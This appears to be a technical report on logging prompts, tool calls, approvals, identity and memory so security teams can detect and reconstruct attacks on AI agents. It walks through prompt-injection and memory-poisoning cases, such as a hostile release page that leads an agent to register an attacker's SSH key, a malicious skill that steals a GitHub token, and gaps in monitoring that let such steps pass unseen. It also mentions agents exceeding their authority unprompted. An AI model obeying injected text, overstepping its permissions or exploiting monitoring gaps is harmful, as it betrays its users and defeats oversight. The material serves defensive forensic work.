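# Application-layer telemetry for monitoring the security of AI agents

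## How an agent works and why its attacks are hard to see in ordinary logs

Application-layer telemetry records the prompts sent to an AI agent's model, the text the model returns, tool calls, memory reads and writes, and the identifiers that link these into one sequence. An agent here is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can request an action, receive the result and decide on the next one. People use agents for office work, shopping and software maintenance. Much of this work requires the agent to read material written by strangers, some of it hostile. Security teams collect the telemetry to detect an attack while the agent is running, and to establish afterwards how the attack got in and what it did.

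Ordinary security logs cover logins, network connections, processes and file accesses. They still matter for agents, but an attack on an agent can consist entirely of logins, connections and file accesses that the agent had permission to make.

### One run, step by step

The software around the model is called the *harness*. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) defines it as the runtime layer that coordinates tool execution, context management, safety enforcement and session persistence. The model only takes in and produces text, so the harness carries out every action the agent takes.

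*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a run of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Codex assembles a *context*, which is all the text the model receives for one call: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a message about file permissions and network access, any standing instructions from the user, a note on the working directory and, last, the user's request. Each message has a role, such as developer or user, which indicates how much weight the model should give it.

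The model then either writes a final answer or makes a *tool call*, a structured request that the harness run a function, command or service with given arguments. In Bolin's example, the model returns a reasoning record and a call to the shell tool with the command that prints the README. The reasoning record contains a readable summary and an encrypted part that OpenAI's server can decrypt. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the context under the call's identifier, and queries the model again. The file's contents are now in the same context as the user's request. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model writes a message to the user instead of another call.

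That message ends the turn. When the user replies, Codex sends the whole history again with the new message at the end. When the history nears the model's limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation, which is called compaction. The live context then no longer contains the original steps, so a security reviewer who wants them later needs a separate record.

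The shell tool is part of Codex. Other tools come from outside through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol that agents use to discover and call external tools, and Codex's sandbox does not cover them. In the MCP version released on July 28, each tool call is a self-contained request with the tool's name and arguments (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That version also removed sessions, so two calls from the same run no longer share a session ID. A trace identifier can link them instead. The post on the release candidate specifies the names of the fields that carry this identifier, which allows one trace to follow a call from the host application through the MCP server to the services behind it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

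A harness may also start *sub-agents*, child agents that take over part of a task. As *RocketSmith* (2026) describes them, each has its own context, instructions and selection of tools, and the parent receives only a summary of the child's final response. If a sub-agent reads a hostile web page, the text of the page is in the child's context, but the parent's context may contain only a harmless-looking summary.

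*Memory* is information that persists after a session ends. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) builds persistent state from earlier sessions into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. If the README run had used a harness like this, the agent could have written a note that this user likes bike sheds in diagrams, and a session weeks later would have started with that note in its system prompt. A harmful note could reach later sessions in the same way.

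None of this guarantees that anyone keeps a record of events. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists an auditable account of events among a harness's components, but notes that not every harness includes all the optional components.

### Logs, spans, traces and trajectory logs

OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines a *log* as a timestamped message that a service or other component emits. (OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for such data.) The message need not belong to any particular request. For the README run, a log might record only that a shell command started at a certain time, with nothing to connect the command to the user, request or model output behind it.

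A *span* is a record of one operation, with a name, start time, end time and attributes. A *trace* is the set of spans from one execution, linked by shared identifiers. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define standard names for agent operations. Under these conventions, the README run would produce an "invoke_agent" span for the run, a "chat" span for each model call and an "execute_tool" span for the shell command. The conventions are still in "Development" status. They make recording message text opt-in, so a trace can include every span but none of the text the agent read.

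A *trajectory log*, or transcript, is the ordered record of what an agent observed, produced and did in one run. These logs vary greatly in detail. The list of items that Codex sends back to the model is close to a full transcript until compaction shortens it. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) uses a much less detailed log from GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent. That log contains the user's task, the research plan, links to web pages and the requests to the model provider, but no concrete function calls.

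All of these terms concern what the data describe, not where they are captured. The data can be captured in the harness, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, at the model provider, on the network or in the operating-system kernel. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) read an agent's prompts without changing the agent's code. They used eBPF, a Linux facility for running small verified programs in the kernel, to attach probes to the encryption library's functions through which the prompts pass as plain text. These prompts are still application-layer telemetry, although the paper uses "application-level" for instrumentation inside the agent's framework. Zheng, Yu and colleagues object that such instrumentation misses activity that escapes through a single shell command. Their objection is to the capture point and not to the use of prompts as evidence, which their own system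 depends on.

Spans and traces come from distributed tracing, where OpenTelemetry can assemble a trace from spans wherever they were produced. *DiagChain* (2026) describes how attack reconstruction moved from correlating alerts to recovering attack scenarios from host provenance, which records how processes and files on a machine affected one another. In 2024, Dong, Lu and Zhu brought observability to language-model agents with a taxonomy under the name AgentOps.

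### The threats the record has to serve

In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent treats them as instructions to follow. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to download a software release from a site called RedScalar and upload it to a GitHub repository. The release page contains a malicious instruction. The agent continues the user's task, but between the legitimate steps it registers an SSH key (a login credential) that the attacker controls, fetches received emails, verifies the GitHub account and clears its own working memory. In the paper's terms, the *injection point* is the log entry where the malicious content came in, which here is the call that retrieved the page. The four unauthorized calls, in order, form the *attack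 chain*.

*Memory poisoning* plants content in an agent's stored memory or knowledge base so that the agent acts on it later. Cai and colleagues divide it into a poisoning phase and an exploitation phase, which usually occur in separate executions. In some incidents the attacker edits a knowledge-base document directly, outside the application, so only the exploitation is observable. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a forged approval that an agent copies from an untrusted document into persistent history, where the agent may mistake it for real authority during a later task.

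The person giving the instructions may be the attacker. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a separate case, in which a user misuses an agent run by someone else, typically an employer. The operator's rules then limit what the user may ask for. This distinction doesn't apply on a personal machine, where the user and operator are the same person. The model's own refusals may not stop such an attacker. Of the 47 instructions the team gave directly, 40 led to a tool call, though they don't treat this as a general failure rate.

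An agent can also exceed its authority with no attacker present. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the agent risks listed by OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security, include agents that unintentionally reuse, escalate or leak credentials they have inherited. The list also has an entry for "rogue agents". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links most of the entries to incidents, including EchoLeak for hijacked goals, an attack on Gemini's memory for poisoning, and a "meltdown" at the coding platform Replit for rogue behaviour. It names these incidents without describing them, so they show that each of these categories has real examples but give little indication of how common each is.

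These differences matter because each threat has to be judged against a different standard. AgentTracer compares an agent's calls with what the user's request authorizes, and assumes that the attacker could not alter the request. That is sensible for injected instructions, but it would miss a malicious user who requested the harmful calls. An investigator would have to compare those calls with the operator's rules instead. When an agent oversteps its authority on its own, there may be no hostile text, and a search for an injection point would either find nothing or wrongly identify a harmless document as the source.

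### Why each step can succeed

Zhang and colleagues open with an agent doing maintenance from a runbook, a document of routine procedures. One step is to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record (an entry in the internet's public address system). The value is the server's API credential, so when the agent updates the record, whoever controls the domain can read the credential. Reading a file and updating a DNS record are both normal operations, and a log with one line for each would show two successes.

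Attacks are hard to see in ordinary logs partly because an agent works with valid credentials from its user or operator. An attacker who can steer the agent doesn't need to steal a password. In the RedScalar case, the new key is added to the GitHub account through the agent's own access, so an authentication log would show a familiar account taking a permitted action.

Status codes don't reveal these attacks either. Cai and colleagues print a GPT-Researcher log from a run in which a poisoned knowledge base led to false statements in the finished report. The log includes a request to the model provider with the result "200 OK", which means that the provider accepted the request and sent an answer. The code would be the same whether or not the prompt contained a poisoned document. Zheng and colleagues describe a coding agent that picks up a malicious prompt from a search result and inserts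 a backdoor. A monitor in the agent framework might register a successful "execute script" call, and a system monitor might register a shell process writing to a file. Alert rules that look for errors would not fire in either example.

The amount of extra context needed to expose the harm depends on the attack. Comparing the call to register an SSH key with the user's request, which mentioned only a download and an upload, immediately reveals the mismatch. The DNS case is harder because the runbook did ask for the update, so a reviewer has to know where the value came from. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish two things a security decision has to establish: who authorized an action and where its data came from. An agent may be allowed to read a value but not to send it elsewhere.

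### What an investigator asks

Investigators usually work backwards from a deleted file, a strange tool call or a user complaint. Five questions cover most of what they need to find out. The answers here are for the RedScalar run.

| Question | Answer in the RedScalar run |
|---|---|
| What entered? | A malicious instruction on the release page, through the call that retrieved the page |
| What did it influence? | Four calls: registering the key, fetching emails, verifying the account, clearing working memory |
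| Under whose authority did the agent act? | The user authorized a download and an upload; nobody with authority asked for a new key |
| What changed? | The account accepts a key that the attacker controls, and the agent has lost its working memory |
| What else did the agent or the attacker touch? | The emails the agent fetched, and possibly the repository, if anyone has used the key since |

To answer the first question, Cai and colleagues want to identify the exact function call that introduced the malicious content, which they call the compromise entry point. An administrator who knows the entry point can remove one poisoned file from a knowledge base of hundreds instead of rebuilding the whole thing. If the log doesn't record the entry point, developers at least learn where to add a logging statement.

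Answering the fourth question requires evidence from outside the agent's records. A tool result in the log is the tool's report of what happened, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish from the external effect. To find out whether the attacker's key is still active, the investigator has to check GitHub. Written findings also need checking, especially when a language model drafts them. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) argues for checking each generated finding against the records available to support it, because a correct conclusion can still be based on a log entry that does not support it.

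## What to record at each step: prompts, model outputs, tool calls and identity

In the RedScalar run, the agent registered the attacker's SSH key in a single turn of its loop. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney report in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that application logs at Datadog, a monitoring company, could capture an agent's final API call without the prompt, retrieved content or tool result behind it. Such a log would record the key registration but not why the agent made it. To explain the call, an investigator needs a record of each stage of the turn, starting with the text the model received.

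### The context and its sources

The exact text of the context, in order, is the strongest evidence of what the model received. A fresh copy of the release page is weaker evidence because the attacker may have changed the page since. The chat window is also weaker because it may not show the instructions, tool results and recalled memory that the harness adds. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a field for the chat history and require its messages to be in the order the application sent them. System instructions go in their own field when the provider accepts them separately.

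The investigator also needs the source of each part. A hostile sentence could have come from a web page, a file in the repository, a memory entry or a sub-agent's summary, and each source requires a different cleanup. In OpenTelemetry's message format, a tool result carries the identifier of the call that produced it. An investigator who finds the RedScalar instruction inside a tool result can go to that call and read the page's address in its arguments. But the identifier covers everything the call returned, so if one call fetched fifty emails, the investigator still has to work out who sent the hostile one.

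Some text reaches the context without a tool call. Anthropic's monitoring reference for Claude Code, its coding agent, lists events for several of the ways this happens, but the events give little detail. When a user's prompt mentions a file or an external resource, the event records its type but not its name. Hooks, scripts the harness runs at fixed points such as before a tool call, can also add text. The event for a completed hook records how many characters it added, but not the text.

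Claude Code can export the complete request to the model, but an operator has to turn this on, as with most message text. By default, it cuts off the request within an event at 60 KB, a limit Anthropic set to suit storage systems that cap a value at 64 KB. At roughly four characters per token (the unit of text a model processes), that is about 15,000 tokens, so the context of a long run won't fit. Another setting writes complete requests to files on the machine and puts only the file path in the event, so the security team has to collect the files too.

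Commands that run while the harness builds the context need their own log entries, because even a perfect copy of the context can miss an attack. Levine and colleagues describe a malicious skill for Claude Code (a skill is a packaged set of instructions) that Datadog's researchers found in the wild and reproduced in a controlled test. It contained commands that the harness ran while preparing the skill's text. These commands obtained the user's GitHub token and sent it to the attacker before the model received anything. The model then refused to run the skill. A reviewer with only a log of model inputs and outputs would see a suspicious prompt and a refusal, and might well conclude that the defence had worked.

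### Versions and tool definitions

OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model the application requested and the model that answered. In an example from Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a database vendor's guide, the application requested "gpt-4o-mini" and "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18" answered. An investigator re-running the RedScalar step to test whether the page led to the key registration should use the version that answered, because a different model may respond differently to the same context. The provider field is less dependable because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format, and OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider may differ from the actual one.

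The system prompt's version matters for the same reason. The prompt may also contain the operator's rules, which an investigator needs when the user is the attacker. OpenTelemetry's span for a model call has a field for the text of the instructions but none for a version number. An application can put an agent version on the span for the whole run, but this helps only if someone changes the number whenever the prompt changes. A team could instead store each distinct prompt once and record its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, with every call. Claude Code can do something similar in its detailed tracing mode, exporting the full system prompt the first time a session sends it and again after compaction. Anthropic recommends this mode only for debugging, partly because of the volume of data.

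Software between the agent and the model has versions too. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that can act as a proxy between applications and model providers. Levine and colleagues point out that an inventory of models would not have shown which applications depended on those versions.

*Tool definitions* are the names, descriptions and parameters that the harness gives the model for each available tool. For an external tool, whoever runs the MCP server writes the description. Because the model reads it, a hostile operator can put an instruction there instead of in a tool result. If the operator later restores a harmless description, a logged copy may be the only evidence left. Reviewers also need the definition to judge ordinary mistakes, such as a model deleting a file with a tool that was described as archiving it. OpenTelemetry makes this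 field opt-in and advises against filling it by default because of its size. Storing each definition once with a hash would save space here too.

### The model's output

The model's output consists of text, proposed tool calls and a reason for stopping. A log of the text alone can leave out important tool calls. Claude Code's event for a model response includes only text for the user, not tool calls or reasoning. If the model responds to the RedScalar page with only a call to register a key, Claude Code doesn't emit this event.

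Refusals need a separate record because the API returns them as successful responses. Claude Code has a dedicated event for refusals, since they do not trigger its API error event. A refusal in the middle of a routine download is worth investigating because the context may contain instructions that go beyond the user's request.

A reasoning record can help show how the model interpreted the hostile text, though it may not accurately explain why the model acted. These records are often unavailable. Claude Code, for example, removes the model's extended thinking from its telemetry even when an operator exports complete requests and responses. Investigators should therefore be able to trace an attack without a reasoning record.

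### Proposed, approved and executed calls

A tool call in the model's output is a proposal. The harness, a rule, a classifier or a person then decides whether to allow it, and the harness runs it if it is allowed. The proposal, decision and execution need separate records because a call can stop or change at each stage.

If the RedScalar user had refused the request to register a key, nothing would have changed on GitHub. The attempt would still be good evidence that the release page was hostile, which matters because other agents may have read the same page. In Claude Code, a refused call produces a decision event but no result event, so a team that kept only results would have no record of the attempt.

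An approved call may also differ from the proposed one. Claude Code lets a permission decision rewrite a call's arguments, so the arguments in the decision event may not match those in the result event. Reviewers need both versions to tell whether a hook made a dangerous command safe before it ran, and whether the model or a hook wrote the arguments that were executed. An approved call may not run at all, since the user may interrupt the run.

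The decision record should identify who or what approved the call, and Claude Code does this only in part. Its decision event distinguishes between a person's one-time "yes", a saved permission, a hook and configuration. The "config" value covers personal settings, company policy, an automatic classifier and a permission prompt that failed. If a person in the terminal grants access for the rest of the session, the first call counts as a user decision and later calls under that grant count as "config". No field identifies the permission rule or setting that refused a call. When the classifier blocks a call, the event can include the built-in rule it applied, but only if the operator has turned on logging of tool details. A separate safety event used to give the rule's source and a reason code, but Anthropic has stopped sending it.

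Claude Code can use a classifier to review calls, and it denies a call if the classifier is unavailable or returns no usable verdict. It has separate values for these cases, so a reviewer can usually tell an outage from a judgment that the call was unsafe. But a check that fails partway through can still appear as a block, so a partial outage may look like a wave of attacks.

The tool's name is rarely enough for either proposed or executed calls. The name of a narrow tool such as "register SSH key" would alone reveal the mismatch with the user's request, but a call to "Bash" could do almost anything. Claude Code replaces the names of tools on user-configured MCP servers with "mcp_tool" unless the operator turns on tool details. Even the real name would not help in the DNS case from the previous section, because the harm was in the value.

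Investigators can also search for values found in the arguments. For example, a team could use the public key in the RedScalar call to check whether the attacker had added the same key to other accounts. Truncation can remove this evidence. With tool details on, Claude Code shortens any argument value over 512 characters and limits the full set to about 4,000 characters, although it exports shell commands in full in another field. If an agent sends stolen data in the body of a long email, the log may contain only the greeting and the first few lines.

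Results matter because they become part of the next context, as the release page did. They can also help with cleanup. For example, the result of the key registration may include an identifier an administrator can use to revoke the key.

### The human, the agent and the credential

Levine and colleagues recommend keeping three identities separate: the human or service that started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the account that the receiving service authenticated. In the RedScalar run, these were the user, the agent and the user's GitHub account, so an investigator who had only GitHub's log could reasonably think the user had added the key.

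When a developer has signed in with a Claude account, Claude Code attaches the developer's identity to its events and does not use a separate service account. When the developer uses a direct API key or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, the events contain only installation and session identifiers, and the operator has to add the person's name. When people call Claude from a shared Slack channel, it works under the organization's shared identity, so the user fields do not identify who made the request. Claude Code also logs a prompt event for turns that it starts on its own, so a prompt event is not proof that a person typed anything.

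A tool may not use the account that is signed in to Claude. An MCP server, for example, might have its own GitHub token with wider permissions than the developer has. The record needs an identifier for that token, such as its key ID, so that investigators can tell whose authority the agent used. It should not include the token itself, because that would make the log a target for attackers.

### What each field contributes

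The table lists these fields alongside the investigator's questions from the previous section. Memory reads and writes need most of the same fields and some additional ones.

| Field | Question it helps answer | What is lost if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact context, in order | What entered? | The hostile text itself; the reviewer knows only that the agent read something |
| Source of each part of the context | What entered? | The page, file or memory entry to remove |
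| Commands run while building the context | What else did the attacker touch? | Theft that happened before the model received the prompt |
| Model and system-prompt versions | What did it influence? | A fair re-run, and the means to separate an attack from a change in the software |
| Tool definitions as the model saw them | What entered? | Instructions hidden in a description, and what the model had been told the tool would do |
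| Model output and any reasoning record | What did it influence? | Refusals, replies to the user and stated reasons |
| Proposed call with arguments | What did it influence? | Attempts that the harness or a person stopped |
| Approval decision and its source | Under whose authority did the agent act? | The difference between a person's consent and an automatic rule |
| Executed call with arguments | What changed? | Changes made at approval, and the exact target and value |
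| Result | What entered? What changed? | The content that came back, and the tool's own report of the outcome |
| Human, agent and credential | Under whose authority did the agent act? | Who asked, which agent acted and which permissions it used |
| Timestamps and linking identifiers | All of them | The order of events and the connections between records |

### How identifiers join the steps

Each span has the trace ID shared by the whole run, its own ID and, unless it is the first span, the ID of the *parent* span that started it. Tracing software uses these IDs to draw a tree with the agent's run at the top and its model and tool calls underneath. A session or conversation ID groups several traces, such as the turns of one chat.

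An investigator can use this tree to see which operation started which, but not which text influenced the model. In the RedScalar run, the page retrieval and the key registration would both appear directly under the agent's run. Connecting them requires more specific identifiers.

With the relevant exports on, recent versions of Claude Code have enough of these to work backwards from the key registration:

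1. The result event has a tool-call ID, which also appears on the approval decision.
2. Its request ID leads to the model response that contained the call.
3. The response has a request-body ID, which identifies the exact request that produced it.
4. The request contains the context, including the text of the release page.

A prompt ID also links all the events between one user prompt and the next. Claude Code numbers its events, but the numbers restart when a new process resumes a session, so a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one. Anthropic advises sorting by timestamp first and using the numbers only to break ties. Clearing the conversation assigns a new session ID but doesn't restart the numbering.

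To continue a trace on another machine, the harness has to send the trace ID and the current span's ID with its request. It usually puts them in a header called "traceparent", which is part of the W3C Trace Context standard. The MCP server opens its own span with the same trace ID and records the caller's span as the parent. Greptime shows the server span nested under the client span for the same tool call. When tracing is on, Claude Code sends this header with MCP requests over HTTP, though its default settings limit when it does so.

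Sub-agents usually need no network header, because the same harness starts them. In Claude Code, the sub-agent's model and tool calls appear under the parent's tool span. Recent versions also put an agent ID and a parent agent ID on the events, so a team without traces can work out which agent started which. If another agent later resumes the sub-agent, the parent ID changes to that agent's ID, so an investigator needs the sub-agent's earliest events to identify which agent created it.

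### Where the links break

A trace can easily miss what happens after an agent runs a shell command. When tracing is on, Claude Code gives each shell command the current trace identifiers in an environment variable. A program that supports tracing can read the variable and join the trace, but it needs its own export settings because Claude Code does not pass on the ones it uses for its own telemetry. Most ordinary scripts will ignore the variable. If the agent runs a build command that starts a script, and the script uploads a file, the trace may contain only the build command. Process records from the operating system can fill some of this gap.

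If ten agents share one service account, the receiving service's log shows the same account for all of them, so it doesn't show which agent acted. Unless the service records a trace ID, investigators have to match its log entries to tool calls by time and arguments, which may leave several candidates. Personal credentials don't always solve the problem. Levine and colleagues report that configuration files in a software project could make coding agents run the project's code before the developer had sent a prompt. If that code uses the developer's credentials, the service's log may attribute its actions to the developer, and there is no prompt to connect them to.

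If a service has no tracing, or ignores the header, the trace ends with the agent's request to it. The investigator can still see what the agent sent and what came back, but not what the service did in between. If the service has tracing but doesn't receive the identifiers, it starts a separate trace, and nothing in the records links the two.

A company that routes its agents through a gateway for better oversight may unintentionally lose part of its traces. By default, Claude Code sends trace headers only when it is set to connect directly to Anthropic's API, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognize. The same setting controls the trace variable for shell commands, and an administrator has to change it to restore the missing traces. Some agents may also bypass the gateway. Datadog found applications that sent requests straight to model providers such as OpenAI, which an inventory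 based only on gateway traffic would have missed.

Identifiers can also create false connections. In interactive sessions, Claude Code ignores trace identifiers already present in its environment because an automated build or a container may have left them there. Accepting them could place the session inside an unrelated trace.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI cover most of an agent's turn. They define spans for agent runs, model calls (named "inference" in the specification) and tool calls. A retrieval span records a search of a knowledge base or similar store whose results go into the context, and an "invoke_workflow" span records a predefined sequence of steps. The conventions also define separate client and server spans for the two ends of an MCP call. To avoid counting one tool call twice, MCP instrumentation adds its fields to an existing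 tool span if it finds one.

For a security team, the most serious gap is that neither the model-call fields nor the agent fields that OpenTelemetry defines include a decision to approve or refuse a proposed tool call. The proposed call appears in the model's output messages, if their recording is turned on, and the executed call appears on the tool span. A refused call would therefore appear as a proposal with no matching tool span, and a crash or missing instrumentation would look the same.

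The agent fields cover the agent's ID, name and version, but not the human user or the credential. Applications can add their own fields. The conventions also let an agent span identify its data source, but that isn't specific enough to investigate a poisoned knowledge base with hundreds of files. The investigator needs to know which documents the search returned.

Greptime's examples from May 2026 include an MCP session ID, but the July version of MCP removed sessions. Queries that group calls by session ID will need another identifier for servers that use the new version.

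These conventions are not yet stable. Greptime traces them through version 1.41, which added workflow spans and required the name of each tool span to include the tool's name, and reports that they were still in "Development" in May. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them in June to a separate repository, which had no official release by August 21 and still listed them as in Development. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice confirms the new location and says that the project no longer maintains the old page.

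The April 2026 specification marked the chat operation as Development, and the only stable fields it listed for model calls were the general ones for error type, server address and server port. Some secondary sources make the conventions sound more settled. OpenObserve, an observability vendor, describes those for chat and embeddings (numerical representations of text) as "mature" and applies the Development label only to agents and tools.

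Changes to OpenTelemetry's field names can break detection rules. Version 1.37 of its semantic conventions replaced "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", so a rule that relied on the old name would stop matching after an upgrade, without an error. OpenTelemetry also says existing instrumentation should keep its old format by default until the user opts in to the new one, so two services in the same company may use different names for the same field. A security team should record which version each source uses and test its rules after every change.

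### AgentTrace

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) proposes a logging framework for Python agents. (It is not AgentTracer, the attack-tracing system in the RedScalar example.) The framework divides records into three "surfaces". The operational surface covers calls to the agent's own methods, the cognitive surface covers prompts, completions and reasoning, and the contextual surface covers databases, files, web services and other external systems. All three use the same outer fields: a unique ID, a timestamp, the agent's name, the surface, a severity level, a trace ID and a span ID.

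AgentTrace wraps each of the agent's public methods to record when a call starts and whether it completes or raises an error. This lets developers add logging without rewriting the agent. If the returned text contains a marked reasoning section, AgentTrace logs that section separately as a cognitive event. Reasoning and actions therefore appear in the same trace, which would help an investigator find when the agent began to follow hostile instructions.

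The published schema is less useful for establishing exactly what happened. AgentTrace logs summaries of method arguments and results, and the summary of a long web page could easily omit a hostile sentence. AlSayyad and colleagues say the cognitive surface captures raw prompts, among other things, but the stored record they describe has only excerpts of thoughts, plans and reflections, along with the model and token counts. Contextual records usefully include the source and provenance of data, but the common fields have no place for a human user, a credential or an approval decision.

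If exporting fails, AgentTrace writes logs to local files instead, and logging failures never stop the agent. The agent stays available, but it can also keep acting while the central log receives nothing. The paper claims low overhead without reporting measurements, and it doesn't test the framework on an attack. AgentTrace is a reasonable design for a common format, but there is no evidence yet that investigators can use it to reconstruct an incident.

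### Claude Code and Cowork

Anthropic's products show what a team can get from a widely used agent without building its own logging. Niemi, in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, describes how the security team at Elastic, a search and security software company, collected events from Claude Code and from Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app. At that time both exported the same five types:

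- "user_prompt" for the user's request;
- "api_request" for each model call, with its cost, token counts and duration;
- "api_error" for a failed model call;
- "tool_decision" for the approval or refusal of a tool call;
- "tool_result" for the outcome of a tool call.

The list has since grown. Anthropic's reference for Cowork includes a sixth event type, for model responses, and Claude Code now has more than two dozen. The newer ones include permission mode changes, connections to MCP servers, compaction and completed sub-agents. Current versions of Cowork send only metadata unless an administrator chooses otherwise, although Niemi describes it as exporting full details automatically.

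The original five already cover authority better than OpenTelemetry's conventions and AgentTrace, because they include the user's identity and a separate approval decision. But they can be awkward to search, because tool arguments arrive packed into a single field as JSON, a text format for structured data. Niemi's team had to unpack them before it could query individual values such as the shell command or an MCP server's name.

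Their main weakness is in recording the content of tool results. In Claude Code, a "tool_result" event includes the size of the result, whether the call succeeded and how long it took. With tool details on, it also includes the arguments and any error message, but not the text that a successful call returned. An investigator with all five event types from a RedScalar-style attack could see that the agent retrieved the release page and later registered a key, but not the instruction that connected the two.

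An operator can capture the text of a fetched web page in two ways. The first is to turn on tracing, which is still in beta, together with the setting for tool content, which records the output of successful calls to certain tools. Web pages and MCP results are included only from version 2.1.283. The second is to export complete API requests, where the page's text appears in the context of the next model call. For Cowork, Anthropic says events can include prompts, model responses and tool inputs, and organizations on its Enterprise plan can retrieve session transcripts through a separate compliance service.

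## Recording memory: how an attack in one session causes harm in another

Even a complete export of a Claude Code session covers only that session. If the RedScalar page had led the agent to save a note for later instead of registering a key, the export would contain one small, permitted write. The harmful call would come days or weeks later, under a different trace ID and perhaps in a colleague's session. To connect the write to the call, an investigator needs a history of the memory as well as of each run.

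### Where an agent keeps its state

An agent's state is any stored text that can affect its next step. It comes in several forms, which differ in who writes them and how long they last.

| Kind of state | What writes it | How long it lasts | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | The harness, from prompts, tool results and recalled memory | One model call, though most of it carries over to the next | The exact request |
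| Compaction summary | A model, when the context fills up | Usually the rest of the session | The summary and the messages it replaced |
| Long-term memory entry | The agent, a memory module or a user | Until someone edits or deletes it | Every version and every read |
| Knowledge-base document | Usually people or other software | Until its owner changes it | The document's version or hash at each retrieval |
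| Retrieval index | Indexing software, from documents or memory entries | Until the software rebuilds it | The document version behind each indexed passage |
| File the agent leaves for itself | The agent, with ordinary file tools | Until someone deletes it | The path, the content and the session that wrote it |

A *retrieval index* is a searchable copy of other material, usually split into short passages. It needs its own record because it can be out of date. If an administrator deletes a poisoned document and nobody rebuilds the index, the agent may keep retrieving passages from that document.

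These categories can overlap. In Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts the agent, long-term memory consists of text files. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that each session starts with a fresh context and that the service mounts any attached memory store as a directory. The agent reads and writes the store with its usual file tools, so memory operations appear in the event stream as ordinary tool calls, and a reviewer has to recognize them by the directory's path. A single shell command that searches the whole directory could put text from dozens of entries into the context.

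The agent can write to an attached store unless the developer makes it read-only. Because of the risk of memory poisoning, Anthropic recommends read-only access for any store that the agent doesn't need to change.

### Why one trace contains half the attack

*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies "memory control flow attacks", in which a stored instruction changes which tools an agent calls, or in what order. The paper measures injection and attack success separately. Injection succeeds if the agent stores the instruction, while the attack succeeds only if the agent later retrieves it during a harmless task and changes its tool calls as a result.

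A trace of the first session contains the hostile content and the write to memory, but no harm. The harm appears in the trace of the second session, along with an innocent request from the user and a passage that looks like the agent's own notes. A reviewer with only the second trace could reasonably conclude that the model made a mistake. The two traces share no identifier unless both the write and the read record the ID of the memory entry.

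Sometimes no trace records the original attack, because the attacker edited a knowledge-base document outside the application. In the GPT-Researcher case that Cai and colleagues describe, the log was enough to rule out a model error and manipulated web pages. That left the knowledge base as the suspected source, but the log didn't identify the file. Cai and colleagues propose logging the arguments of the function call that loads each document, immediately before the call runs.

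An investigator could learn the file's name from this, but not who changed it. That requires the document store's history, such as a file server's audit log. Recording a hash of each retrieved document would help connect the agent's telemetry to that history. If the agent retrieved a file with one hash on Monday and another on Thursday, someone changed it in between, and the investigator has three days of file-server logs to search. Similarly, a memory entry with no matching write event suggests that something changed the memory store without going through the agent.

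### What a memory record needs

A usable history has three types of event, each with its own fields:

- A write event needs the entry's ID and version, its content or a hash of it, the time, the writer, the session and the source that led to the write.
- A read event needs the session, the search query, and the ID, version and rank of each entry that the search returned.
- A change event, which covers edits, merges, summaries and deletions, needs the versions before and after, and whoever or whatever made the change.

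The source is the field teams are most likely to get wrong, because "the agent" is accurate but doesn't identify where the information came from. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) proposes a record for each memory entry that separates the writer from the material behind the entry. The record includes a hash of the original data, a hash of the context at the time of writing and a list of *parents*, the earlier entries that may have influenced this one. The writer also signs the record cryptographically. The signature stops outsiders from adding entries under a false name, but it doesn't expose a poisoned note that the agent itself wrote.

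A hash takes little space and can prove that a surviving copy is genuine, but it can't recover deleted text or match text that software has reworded. Memory modules typically use a language model to summarize, extract or rewrite each record before storing it, according to *MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on agent memory by a different team from the one behind AGATE. An investigator who searches the store for a sentence from a hostile email may therefore find nothing, so the write event should point to the original as well as the stored version.

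Anthropic's hosted service already keeps much of the write history. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, every change to a memory adds a version that records whether the change created, modified or deleted it. The version also records the actor, which can be a session, a user, a service account or an API key. If the actor is a session, an investigator has to look up that session to find who started it and which web page or email led to the write. Renaming a memory counts as a modification, so it is safer to track a memory by its ID than by its path.

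Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes this log as a way to tell which agent and session a memory came from. The log doesn't show which sessions read the memory, because reads don't create versions. To find those sessions, an investigator has to search the tool calls of every session that had the store attached.

The query and rank matter because a search usually returns only the few best matches. The query shows what kind of request retrieves a poisoned entry, and therefore which other tasks to check. The rank shows whether the entry was a strong match or was only just included. Both are hard to recover later, because the same search may return different results once the store has grown or the team has changed its search software.

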